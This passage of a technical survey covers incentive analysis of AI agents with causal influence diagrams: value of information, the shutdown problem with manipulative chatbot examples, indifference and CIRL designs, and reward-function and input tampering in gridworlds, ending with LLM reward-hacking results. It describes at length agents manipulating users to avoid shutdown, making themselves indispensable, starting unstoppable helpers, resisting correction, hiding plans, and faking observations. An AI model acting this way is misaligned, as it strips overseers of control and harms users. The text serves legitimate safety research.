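The tests above cover only one decision, but a supervised agent usually receives a series of instructions. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022), van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt proved a complete test for value of information with several decisions. The analyst deletes nonrequisite links one at a time and rechecks the rest after each deletion, since removing one link can make another nonrequisite. The order of deletion doesn't affect the final graph. An observed chance variable can have positive value of information exactly when its link to the decision remains in that graph.

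The result requires the graph to be *soluble*, which means the agent can work out its best rule for a later decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. Any agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions meets this requirement.

The proof is harder with several decisions than with one because a later choice can make an earlier observation unnecessary. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin flip before each of two decisions and earns 1 if the second decision matches it. The agent does not need to look at the coin the first time. To build a model in which the first look is valuable, van Merwijk and colleagues add a second task. The first decision now determines which of two hidden bits the agent sees. At the second decision, the agent must name a position and the bit in that position. It earns 1 if the bit is correct and another 1 if the position matches the coin.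 The agent can be sure only of the bit it has seen, so to guarantee a total of 2, it must look at the coin before the first decision and choose to see the bit in the matching position.

One application of the test is to a setting in which a human suggests an action at each step and the agent, which sees only the suggestion, chooses what to do. Every suggestion can have positive value of information. The same is true in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the human also acts on the world directly.

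The theorem doesn't cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions, because the test can flag such a memory as valuable when it is worthless. For example, if utility depends only on two decisions, the agent can settle both in advance and never needs to recall the first. Van Merwijk and colleagues also left response incentives in settings with several decisions to future work, so their result shows when a later instruction could be useful but isn't a complete test for whether the agent must respond to it.

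Graphs that aren't soluble are harder still to check. Suppose an agent makes two decisions. It sees the result of a coin flip before the first, but before the second it sees only its first choice. If it must name the result in its second decision, it can use the first to record what it saw and be right every time instead of half the time. But what the first choice tells it about the coin depends on the rule it used to make that choice, so the graph isn't soluble.

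Lee and Bareinboim's (2020) test can prove observations worthless in such graphs. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) proved that one of the test's conditions is necessary: in a wide class of graphs where that condition fails for every observation, each observation is valuable in at least one model. They could not prove the same for the remaining conditions. In some graphs, the agent can store the information in its other decisions and recover it later, so it doesn't need the observation they were trying to prove valuable. So even when the test doesn't prove an instruction worthless to a forgetful agent, there may be no model in which the agent gains from it.

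## Testing whether a human keeps control over shutdown

Control over shutdown depends on both an agent's influence over its overseer and its response to instructions, but the tests so far treat these separately. Carey and Everitt model both together and judge the agent by the outcome for the human.

Their *shutdown problem* is a SCIM with two decisions and a directed path

D1 → H → D2 → S → U

in which each arrow may stand for a longer chain. D1 is what the agent does before the human decides whether to stop it. H is the human's request, and H = 0 means "shut down". D2 is the agent's response. S is 0 if the agent has shut down, and U is utility. In the earlier examples U was the agent's own score, but here it is the human's, and the agent may be maximising something else. A utility of 0 is neutral, so Carey and Everitt call a policy *beneficial* if E[U] ≥ 0.

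D2 and S are separate because an agent may choose to stop but fail to do so. If it used D1 to start other agents that keep running, S is not 0 until they have stopped too. A human may also be able to force a shutdown, in which case H determines S regardless of D2. For an agent that acts many times, the analyst can apply the model at each step, with the current action as D2 and everything before it as D1.

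### A chatbot that can shape the request

In Carey and Everitt's running example, a chatbot learns to keep people talking for as long as possible. Half of its users are better off continuing the conversation (L = 1) and half are worse off (L = 0). Continuing (S = 1) is worth 1 to the first group and −1 to the second, and stopping (S = 0) is worth 0 to both, so a user's utility is U = S(2L − 1). If the chatbot doesn't influence them, users ask it to stop exactly when stopping is better for them. But the chatbot can steer the conversation so that every user asks for the opposite.

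| Policy | Users better off continuing | Users better off stopping | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Manipulate and invert | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Manipulate and obey | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Respect and invert | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Always continue | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A chatbot that maximises conversation time would always continue the conversation. This policy barely counts as beneficial, because the gains of one half cancel the losses of the other.

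The policy that respects users and obeys them gives them the same average utility as the one that manipulates them and then does the opposite of what they ask. After the manipulation, the only users who ask to stop are those who are better off continuing, so doing the opposite gives everyone the better outcome. But no user can stop the manipulative chatbot by asking, and a test based only on users' average utility would not detect this.

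### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define three conditions. Write pa_H for what the human can see when making the request, and U_{S=0} for the utility the human would get if the agent shut down. With every expectation taken under the agent's actual policy:

- The agent is *obedient* if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- The human is *vigilant* if H = 0 whenever E[U | pa_H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa_H].
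- The agent is *cautious* if E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, is cautious, and ensures with probability 1 that the human is vigilant. Respect-and-obey meets all three conditions.

The definition of obedience uses do(H = 0), so it covers requests that the human would never actually make. *Weak* shutdown instructability replaces the obedience condition with P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, which means that the agent never in fact disobeys. Suppose every user were better off continuing and the chatbot ignored all requests to stop. Nobody would ask it to stop, so it would be weakly instructable, even though it would keep running if someone did ask.

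Without obedience, the human can give the right instruction and it may have no effect. The respect-and-invert chatbot leaves its users vigilant, and shutting it down would not harm them, but it continues exactly when they need it to stop.

If the human is not vigilant, the agent obeys the wrong instruction. The manipulate-and-obey chatbot does whatever its users ask, but it first manipulates those who would be better off stopping into asking it to continue.

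Without the caution requirement, an agent can make itself indispensable. Suppose the chatbot uses D1 to become the only keeper of a user's contacts and work files, so that the user's utility is −5 if it shuts down and −1 if it keeps running. A vigilant user doesn't ask it to stop, because shutdown would be worse. The chatbot would obey if asked, but the user still ends up at −1, worse off than with no chatbot. Caution only requires shutdown to leave the human well enough off on average, so a cautious agent can still make shutdown very harmful in some situations.

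Vigilance allows false alarms, so a human who always asks for shutdown is vigilant. An agent that frightened its user into always asking could therefore be instructable but useless. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the older requirement that an agent must not try to cause its own shutdown, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe.

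### Why the conditions protect the human

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. The argument can be put briefly. Suppose that in some situation the human can recognise, the agent's policy did worse in expectation than shutting down. A vigilant human would ask the agent to stop, and an obedient agent would stop. The policy would then do exactly as well as shutting down, which contradicts the supposition. So in every situation that can arise,

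E[U | pa_H] ≥ E[U_{S=0} | pa_H]

Averaging over these situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and caution makes the right-hand side at least 0.

This guarantee is fairly modest because it depends on what the human can see. Suppose the payoffs in the earlier instruction example are the human's, and the agent knows whether continuing is harmful but hides it. Continuing is worth slightly more than stopping on average, so a human who lets the agent continue counts as vigilant, even though an honest report would have let the human stop it in the harmful cases. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information, but their definition rules this out only if the agent's policy would otherwise do worse than shutdown, given what the human sees.

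The converse of the theorem fails because manipulate-and-invert is beneficial but not instructable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues more generally that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent.

### Shutting down without being told

An instructable agent needs constant supervision, which may be impractical. The alternative is an agent that works out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if, in every situation that can arise,

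E[U | pa_H] < E[U_{S=0} | pa_H] implies P(S = 0 | pa_H) = 1

If the agent is certain to stop in some situation, its policy does exactly as well there as shutting down, so the inequality on the left can't hold. A shutdown-aligned policy is therefore simply one that never does worse in expectation than shutting down, in any situation the human can recognise. Together with caution, this makes the policy beneficial. Every instructable policy is also aligned, by the proof above.

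Manipulate-and-invert is shutdown aligned because it always stops for users who are better off stopping. It passes the test for vigilance for the same reason, because no user is left in a harmful conversation that they should have asked to end. It is not instructable only because it is disobedient.

Sometimes an aligned agent has to follow instructions anyway. According to Carey and Everitt's Theorem 10, a shutdown-aligned policy is weakly instructable if:

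1. it doesn't shut down every time;
2. D2 determines whether the agent shuts down;
3. whenever the human asks it to stop, or fails to ask when they should, the agent can't rule out that stopping is better;
4. it is cautious.

The reasoning is that an aligned agent must never continue when stopping would be better. So when the human asks it to stop and there is some chance that stopping is better, it has to stop. If the human might have failed to ask, the lack of a request doesn't show that continuing is safe, so an agent that ever continues has to ensure that the human is vigilant. This reasoning doesn't apply to manipulate-and-invert, which violates the third condition. Once the chatbot has manipulated its users, it knows that anyone who asks it to stop is better off if it continues.

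The formula printed for the third condition is stricter than this description. It seems to compare shutting down with the agent's actual policy, as the other definitions do. An aligned policy never does worse than shutting down, so the formula could then hold for such a policy only if the human never asked the agent to stop. For the theorem to cover cases where the human does ask, both this condition and the definition of alignment would have to compare shutting down with continuing.

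### When people change their minds

Manipulate-and-invert works only as long as the chatbot is right about what its users want. In 2020, Alexander Turner proposed testing for this kind of fragility by asking whether the agent would still serve people if their values were different. He called this *non-obstruction* and suggested that it is an underlying reason to want corrigible agents. Michael Dennis replied that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction.

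Carey and Everitt formalise the test with two interventions. One replaces the human's utility function, and the other replaces the rule the human follows in making requests, since people whose values change will usually ask for different things. The agent's policy stays the same. That policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each change, the human's expected utility is at least as high as it would be under shutdown (E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]).

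Suppose users now care only about getting their way, so their utility is 1 when the chatbot does what they ask and −1 when it doesn't. Respect-and-obey earns 1, while manipulate-and-invert earns −1 every time. Manipulate-and-invert is obstructive because shutting down would earn 0 on average, since half the users would have asked for that.

By Theorem 14, a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance, meaning that the human stays vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. It is easy to show that an obedient policy that ensures vigilance is non-obstructive for these changes. The human stays vigilant by assumption. The policy stays obedient because do(H = 0) overrides any new rule for making requests, and the new utilities are downstream of shutdown and so can't affect it. The policy then does at least as well as shutting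 down, by the same argument as before.

For the other direction, Carey and Everitt construct a change that exposes each fault. If the human sometimes fails to request shutdown when they should, the change adds a very large penalty for letting the agent run in those situations. If the agent would disobey a request in some situation, the change has the human make that request and adds a large penalty for disobedience. In both cases, the penalty can be large enough to make shutting down the better outcome.

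This partly confirms Dennis's conjecture, but the theorem has two limits. It doesn't cover a user who comes to dislike the chatbot and also stops paying attention to it. It also leaves out caution, since an agent that has made itself indispensable can do better than shutting down under every set of values and still leave people worse off than if they had never used it.

### Making the agent indifferent to the request

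Designers still need an objective that produces such a policy. The oldest proposal that Carey and Everitt test is *utility indifference*, which Armstrong put forward in 2010. The designers compensate the agent for the reward it loses when someone stops it. They write one reward function for the ordinary task, R_N, and another for shutdown, R_S, such as a penalty of k for still running. If no stop request comes, the agent gets R_N. If one comes, it gets R_S plus a compensation of

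E[R_N | H = 1] − E[R_S | H = 0]

At D1, the agent's expected reward is then E[R_N | H = 1] no matter how likely a stop request is, so it gains nothing by changing that likelihood. The agent's first action has fixed the compensation by D2, so it does best after a stop request by avoiding the penalty.

The weakness is that the agent chooses its first action as if no stop request will ever come. Suppose it can start a helper program that nobody can stop, and doing so adds 0.5 to its ordinary reward. The agent starts the helper because the compensation will cover any resulting penalty.

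Carey and Everitt prove in Proposition 16 that utility indifference gives a weakly instructable policy for a suitable k, under four assumptions:

1. Any first action that is best for E[R_N | H = 1] ensures that the human is vigilant.
2. Any such action also leaves the agent able to obey afterwards.
3. Both instructions have positive probability under every policy.
4. Every policy is cautious.

The most important assumptions are the first two, that an agent with no stake in the shutdown request won't mislead the human or start a helper that can't be stopped. These are much of what a designer would want to establish.

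*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with the helper. The agent maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

The agent has to do well in two imagined worlds, one where the human lets it continue and one where the human tells it to stop. Because the formula sets the human's request regardless of what the agent does, the agent gains nothing by trying to influence it. This is a special case of a path-specific objective, which counts only effects that travel along chosen causal paths. If k is 10, starting the helper gains the agent 0.5 in the first world and loses it 10 in the second, so the agent does not start it.

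Proposition 17 therefore assumes less than Proposition 16. It requires that some obedient policy exists and that, for every large enough k, the optimal policies are cautious and ensure vigilance. These conditions guarantee full instructability, because the agent has prepared for a stop request even if none would ever come. But the proposition still assumes vigilance, and neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the human informed.

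Carey and Everitt's counterexample defeats both methods. Half of the people who use a system want it to continue, which is worth 1 to them, and half want it to stop, in which case continuing costs them 3. The system can manipulate people so that half of those who want it to stop fail to ask. Manipulation also happens to earn it a small bonus whenever no stop request comes. Under either method the system takes the bonus and then obeys whatever requests it receives. The average utility is 1/2 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = −1/4, while shutting down would give 0 and respectful obedience would give 1/2. (The payoffs here differ from the printed formula, which doesn't give the −1/4 that Carey and Everitt report.)

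The manipulation is a side effect, like the drained power supply in the earlier example. The system has no instrumental control incentive on the request, but the human still loses control of it.

### Letting the agent learn what the human wants

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) in 2016. Instead of a separate reward, a CIRL agent maximises the human's own expected utility, E[U]. It doesn't know the values L that U depends on, but learns about them from what the human does. In the same group's 2017 off-switch game, such an agent lets the human switch it off, because the human's reaching for the switch is evidence that continuing would be bad.

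By Carey and Everitt's Proposition 18, a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned if it knows the human's values by the time of D2, knows what the human saw, and can control its own shutdown, and if the human never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better. If the conditions of Theorem 10 also hold, the agent is weakly instructable too.

These conditions often fail. In the chatbot example, a CIRL agent has no reason to prefer respect-and-obey to manipulate-and-invert, since both earn 0.5 and no policy earns more. If the manipulation also entertained users slightly, the agent would manipulate them and invert their requests.

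An agent that decodes requests in this way can also decode them wrongly. In Carey and Everitt's second counterexample, a person wants one of three things with equal probability: shutdown, task 1 or task 2. Doing the task they want is worth 1, doing a task they don't want costs 1, and shutting down is worth 0. Manipulation shifts the person's answer one place along the list, with the last option wrapping round to the first. In one version of the model it shifts answers forwards, and in the other it shifts them backwards. Suppose it also adds 0.1 to the person's utility whenever the agent does a task. (The printed bonus is 1, which would exactly cancel the loss from doing an unwanted task.)

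| Policy | Agent right about the shift | Agent wrong about the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate, then decode the answer | 0.73 | −0.60 |
| Don't manipulate, follow the answer | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An agent that is more than 95% sure of the direction manipulates and decodes. If it is wrong, it never does what the person wants, and the person would have been better off shutting it down. They can't correct the error with instructions, because the agent misreads every one. The instructable policy in the second row earns the same whether or not the agent is right about the direction.

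Other work has found further limits. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2017 that when a human isn't perfectly rational, an agent that acts on inferred preferences can do better for them than one that obeys literally, so it has a good reason to disobey, provided its inference is sound. *The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights a caveat from the off-switch paper: if the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to stop. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues found that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

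### Imposing the conditions directly

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm, *constrained optimisation*, maximises E[R] for any reward R, subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. If the chatbot's reward is conversation time, the obedience constraint means it can't continue after a stop request, and vigilance means it can't trick the users who need to make one. The best remaining policy is respect-and-obey, under which the chatbot talks to half its users instead of all of them.

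The algorithm returns an instructable policy whenever some policy meets the constraints (Proposition 19). This follows directly from the definition, so counterexamples like those above are impossible. But the algorithm is hard to apply because vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility, whereas obedience depends only on whether the agent shuts down when asked. If designers could write U down, they could build an agent that maximised it, and instructions would be largely unnecessary. If they wrote it down wrongly, the agent would enforce the wrong constraints. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility to protect against such mistakes.

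Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves and accept that an algorithm that takes U as an input is not a satisfactory solution. They reply that designers can approach vigilance and caution without knowing U in full, and that the definitions show what such methods have to achieve. For vigilance, they suggest having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan and training the agent to describe the consequences of its plans. They also suggest using indifference methods to remove reasons to lie, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to detect lies. For caution, they point to penalties that favour actions with small or reversible effects. They add that instructability could help with non-obstruction even when U is known.

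This reply is reasonable, but it makes the algorithm a specification that other methods have to meet, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short because vigilance has to hold with probability 1. How much a small failure rate matters depends on the stakes. If the agent does worse than shutting down in a fraction δ of situations, and by at most M in each, the human loses at most δM on average compared with shutting down. A failure rate of one in a thousand is tolerable if the worst outcome is a few wasted hours, but not if it is a catastrophe. Later work has also found obedience the easiest part to secure. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies a goal so that an agent pursuing it shuts down on request, but relies on the original goal for vigilance and caution.

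Carey and Everitt see it as an advantage that their definition concerns behaviour, so a tester needn't look inside the agent or assume that it maximises utility. This works for obedience, because a tester can issue stop requests and see whether the agent stops. To test vigilance, the tester also has to judge whether the human should have asked the agent to stop, which requires a view of what is good for the human. The result also applies only to the human in the test, since a policy that is instructable with an attentive expert may not be with a distracted one.

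### What an instructable agent may still do

The definition permits some manipulation. An instructable agent may influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions about matters other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good that letting it run leaves the person no worse off. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. It could even manipulate someone into being vigilant. Soares and colleagues, by contrast, required that an agent not try to manipulate its programmers at all. That requirement would need a definition of what an agent intends, which Carey and Everitt leave out.

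They also leave open what counts as shutting down. In the model, S is either 0 or 1. Cutting the power is enough for a simple program, but could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network and useless against one that has passed its work to other agents. Ideally, they write, the agent should stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user. A network controller that obeyed a stop request might therefore have to keep working for hours to hand over control, and an observer might struggle to tell this from stalling. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition, under which an agent may resist shutdown for a time, even by inappropriately influencing the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later.

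## Optimising the current reward function

The objectives compared so far treat the agent's reward function as fixed. In practice it is usually a program that the agent may be able to access, and designers often need to change it later because they got it wrong or train it on people's feedback. An agent that maximises the reward it receives could gain by rewriting the program or avoiding the designers' corrections. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this *reward-function tampering* and look for designs that remove the incentive for it.

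Their definition of tampering starts from the conditions under which the user expects the reward function to match the intended task, such as that nobody alters its code and that the user's corrections reach it. An agent tampers if it influences the reward function by making one of these conditions fail. Avoiding a correction therefore counts as tampering, even if the agent never changes the code.

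### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's main example is a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one tile at a time and pushes objects by walking into them. The designers want diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. Two numbers, the reward parameters, set the value of each object, so that at time t the agent receives

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area)

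Each parameter has its own tile, and stepping on the tile switches the parameter between −1 and +1. Another tile represents the user. When the agent steps on it, the user sets both parameters to their intended values. The parameters start out wrong, so at first the agent earns reward for rocks.

| Reward parameters | One rock in the goal area | One diamond | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial values | 1 | −1 | 0 |
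| After the user's correction | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both set to +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The conditions here are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't step on the parameter tiles. An optimal standard agent breaks them to set both parameters to +1 and collect everything. It either avoids the user and steps on the diamond tile, or passes the user and then steps on the rock tile.

The diagram shows why, with a node Θ_t for the reward function in force at each time step and a path from the first action through Θ_2 to the reward R_2. The designers want the agent to earn its reward along the path through the state S_2 instead, because the user benefits from diamonds in the goal area and not from the value of a parameter. Claim 1 of the paper is that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental control incentive ("instrumental goal" in the paper) to tamper with its reward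 function. One exception is an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that tampers with its reward to maximise it over the whole future would also gain by preventing people from turning it off or undoing the tampering. If discovery would lead to shutdown, the agent would do best to hide its plans until they could succeed. The argument assumes a very capable agent with a long horizon. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar danger but also a milder outcome, in which an agent that has rewritten its goal doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. The paper leaves open when to expect each outcome.

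### Changing one subscript

At time k, a standard agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over t from k + 1 to the final step m

Under *current-reward-function optimisation*, it maximises the expected value of

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over the same steps

At time k, the agent predicts future states and scores them all with the current reward function, whose parameters are Θ_k. Changing Θ_2 therefore no longer changes how the agent at time 1 scores a state. The agent would still get a higher score if Θ_k gave higher rewards, so Θ_k can have positive value of control. But Θ_k is already fixed when the agent acts, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it.

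Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem. His *Goedel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its utility function. The program makes a change only after proving that, by its current utility function, switching to the new code is worth more than keeping the old. Keeping the old code includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that the program shouldn't wait.

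Daniel Dewey discussed the same method in 2011, as did Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. The 2016 paper on self-modification illustrates it with a chess program that enters its moves as text. A bug lets the program submit a command that makes its utility function always return 1. An agent that judges the future by its future utility function would submit the command, but one that uses its current utility function would not, because its later moves would no longer aim at winning. Everitt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, every optimal policy for the second kind of agent makes only harmless modifications, provided the agent foresees how they would change its behaviour. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had shown only that at least one optimal policy does not modify the utility function.

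### Planning when the objective may change

An agent that optimises its current reward function can undo its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after its reward function is corrected, push them out to make room for diamonds. Such behaviour is *time-inconsistent* (TI). Designers can deal with this in two ways, which differ in what the agent assumes about its own later actions.

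A *TI-considering* agent predicts that each later action will serve the reward function in force at that time. It plans backwards from its last decision. For every state and reward function it might face there, it finds the best action under that reward function. It then does the same for the previous decision, taking the later actions as given, and continues back to the present.

A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if all its later actions will optimise its current reward function. It picks the best plan on that assumption, takes the plan's first action, and plans again at the next step with whatever reward function it has by then. Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used this approach in 2016 to design agents that people can safely interrupt.

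Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose the board has one rock and one diamond, and the agent first picks a route and then decides what to push. The direct route crosses the user's tile and leaves time for the objects to spend 10 steps in the goal area. Walking around the user leaves 8 steps, and crossing both the user's tile and the rock tile leaves 7. Each agent values the routes as follows:

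| Route | Standard | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the user | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Around the user | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Through the user, then over the rock tile | 14 | 0 | 7 |

The standard agent takes the third route, sets both parameters to +1 and collects both objects. The TI-considering agent foresees that a correction would lead it to push the diamond, which earns −1 per step under its current reward function, so it walks around the user and collects the rock. The TI-ignoring agent expects to push the rock whichever way it goes, so it takes the direct route. The user corrects it on the way, and it pushes the diamond instead. Optimal agents of each design also behave this way in the original gridworld.

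The diagram for the TI-considering agent has a path from the first action to Θ_2, then to the second action, the third state and the reward that Θ_1 assigns to that state. Claim 2 is that, under three assumptions, the only incentive such an agent may have regarding its future reward function is to preserve it. The agent would accept a change that left its later choices optimal under its current reward function, such as doubling every reward.

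The TI-considering agent no longer gains by inflating its reward, but it protects its current reward function whether or not it is correct. By the paper's definition it still tampers, since it walks around the user. According to the 2016 paper, an agent of this kind will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function, so the design isn't corrigible.

Claim 3 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental control incentive on its future reward function. The claim needs only two of the three assumptions. In the diagram of the agent's planning problem, later actions are chosen to optimise the current reward function, Θ_1, so no path leads from the future reward function, Θ_2, to any reward that the agent counts.

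That diagram describes how the agent plans, not what will happen. In the real gridworld, changing Θ_2 changes later actions, and the TI-ignoring agent's forecast of 10 for the direct route is wrong when judged by its current reward function. The safety of the design depends on this error, so a training method has to preserve it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some common algorithms may do so without special effort, since Q-learning tends towards the TI-ignoring design, while some variants of SARSA tend towards the TI-considering one.

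### Three assumptions and how they fail

**The reward function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's actions, so no arrow runs from Θ_t to a state. This assumption fails if others can read the reward function and react to it. An agent might then change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. In the gridworld, suppose a guard opens a storeroom full of rocks whenever the rock parameter is −1, taking this as a sign that the agent won't steal them. A TI-ignoring agent that currently earns reward for rocks may then step on the rock tile, because it plans as if it would still collect rocks afterwards, when in fact the changed parameter will make it leave them alone.

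**The reward function is uninformative about how the world will change.** Given the current state and action, knowing the reward functions so far doesn't help to predict the next state:

P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t, Θ_1, …, Θ_t) = P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t)

Suppose a cleaning robot doesn't know whether the cellar has flooded, but its owner does. The robot could set its reward for cleaning the cellar to zero and watch whether the owner restores it. If the owner leaves it at zero, the cellar is probably flooded. A TI-considering robot may therefore tamper to get information. A TI-ignoring robot has no such reason to tamper if it also plans as if its later decisions will ignore later reward functions, which is why Claim 3 doesn't need this assumption.

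**The reward function is state-based.** The reward for a future state depends on that state, not on the reward function in force at the time. A penalty for self-modification breaks this assumption. Suppose the designers subtract 5 at every step on which the parameters differ from their initial values. Under its current reward function, the TI-ignoring agent then values the direct route at 10 × (1 − 5) = −40, so it walks around the user to avoid the penalty, and a measure meant to prevent tampering leads it to resist correction. The 2016 paper argues that such penalties are unnecessary and that designers may struggle to write one that still allows useful changes such as faster code.

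Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings won't fully meet the assumptions. The diagram represents each assumption as a missing arrow, so an analyst can at least check them one by one.

### What a TI-ignoring agent gives up

A TI-ignoring agent doesn't prepare for correction. If it could save a step by smashing the diamond to clear a path to the rock, it would do so even if it knew that the user was about to correct it. The corrected agent would then have no diamond to collect. An agent that planned for a change in its objective could keep both objects intact. Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions allow this kind of planning. In both designs, the agent learns its objective but can't steer what it learns.

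The agent doesn't seek correction either. In the gridworld, it reaches the user only because the user's tile lies on the shortest route. If the tile were two steps to the side, it would go straight past and collect rocks. This matters less where the user can come to the agent.

The TI-ignoring agent also doesn't protect its reward function from accidents. It would step on a parameter tile that lay on its shortest route, much as the agent with the fast method earlier drained its off switch's power supply. The 2016 paper names self-damage as the main risk for TI-ignoring agents and resistance to modification as the main risk for TI-considering ones. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The TI-ignoring design looks better for human control because the agent doesn't resist repairs,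 so a user can fix accidental damage if they notice it and it hasn't disabled the means of correction.

### Tampering with what the reward function sees

The chess program that leaves its utility function alone might still alter the chessboard program to report a win. Everitt and colleagues call this *input tampering*. A reward function uses observations as evidence about the task, and the agent tampers with these inputs if it changes how the observations relate to the task beyond the range the designers intended. For example, a robot can turn its head and stay within that range, but taping a picture over its camera would be tampering.

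In a second version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and the diamond stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. In the causal influence diagram, this strategy follows a path from the action, through the relation between state and observation, to the observation and then the reward. Optimising the current reward function leaves this path intact, because that function would also score fake diamonds highly.

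In 2011 Ring and Orseau described an extreme case, the *delusion box*, which lets an agent replace its observations with any it likes. Hibbard sets out their argument. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r < 1 be the average reward it can earn without using the box. Using the box earns the maximum reward of 1 if the box exists, so it is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is 0.5, and it can explore until p is that high. Hibbard notes that this is not a complete proof.

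An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has one reason not to blind the reward function, because it would also blind itself and lose information it needs. An agent with a separate camera could blind the reward function without losing any information.

A reward function that depends on the agent's whole history of actions and observations could solve the problem in principle. If some fixed sequence of moves reliably completes the task, the function can reward only that sequence. In the gridworld, it would reward moving one step up, one step right and then stopping. But designers who knew the right moves could program them directly.

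Hibbard's remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, using observations only to inform those beliefs. He compares this with his confidence that his dogs are resting in the kitchen, though he can't see or hear them, and with watching a film without taking it for real. In his version, the agent learns a model of its environment and averages its utility over the hidden states z that the model considers possible:

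u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, model) × u(h, z)

where h is the history of actions and observations. If the agent gives a 10% probability to a diamond being in the goal area and then tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens, the probability should stay at 10%, because the agent knows where the picture came from. A reward based on that belief doesn't rise.

However, an agent can have an incentive to control the beliefs themselves. One model might encode 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might encode it as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour after retraining, even though nothing in the world had changed. A TI-considering agent may therefore have an incentive to preserve its predictive model, which could include resisting further training. A TI-ignoring agent has no such incentive if the reward function is fixed, the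 model is private, and the agent plans as if its later decisions won't use later models as information.

Even then, the remedy works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may gain by entering belief states that the reward function misinterprets. The agent must also be able to observe, at least sometimes, whether it has made progress. The gridworld meets this condition because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it later. Hibbard adds that designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what they care about, in words or images for example, and hope that something in the learned model matches. He supports his proposal with two examples but gives no general proof.

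Under all these assumptions, designers can remove both tampering incentives by combining belief-based rewards with the TI-ignoring design. They still have to work out which reward function to write.

### Language models in gridworlds

Everitt and colleagues left turning these designs into practical algorithms and testing them to later work. A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 work that trains language models or other agents to optimise their current reward function. One obstacle is that the method needs an agent that predicts future states and scores them, whereas the usual reinforcement learning of language models strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward.

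Recent experiments have tested the standard design. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of older safety gridworlds into text and compared the reward that models observe with a hidden score for what the designers want. In one task, the agent should water tomatoes but can instead make dry ones look watered, which is a form of input tampering. Without training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both.

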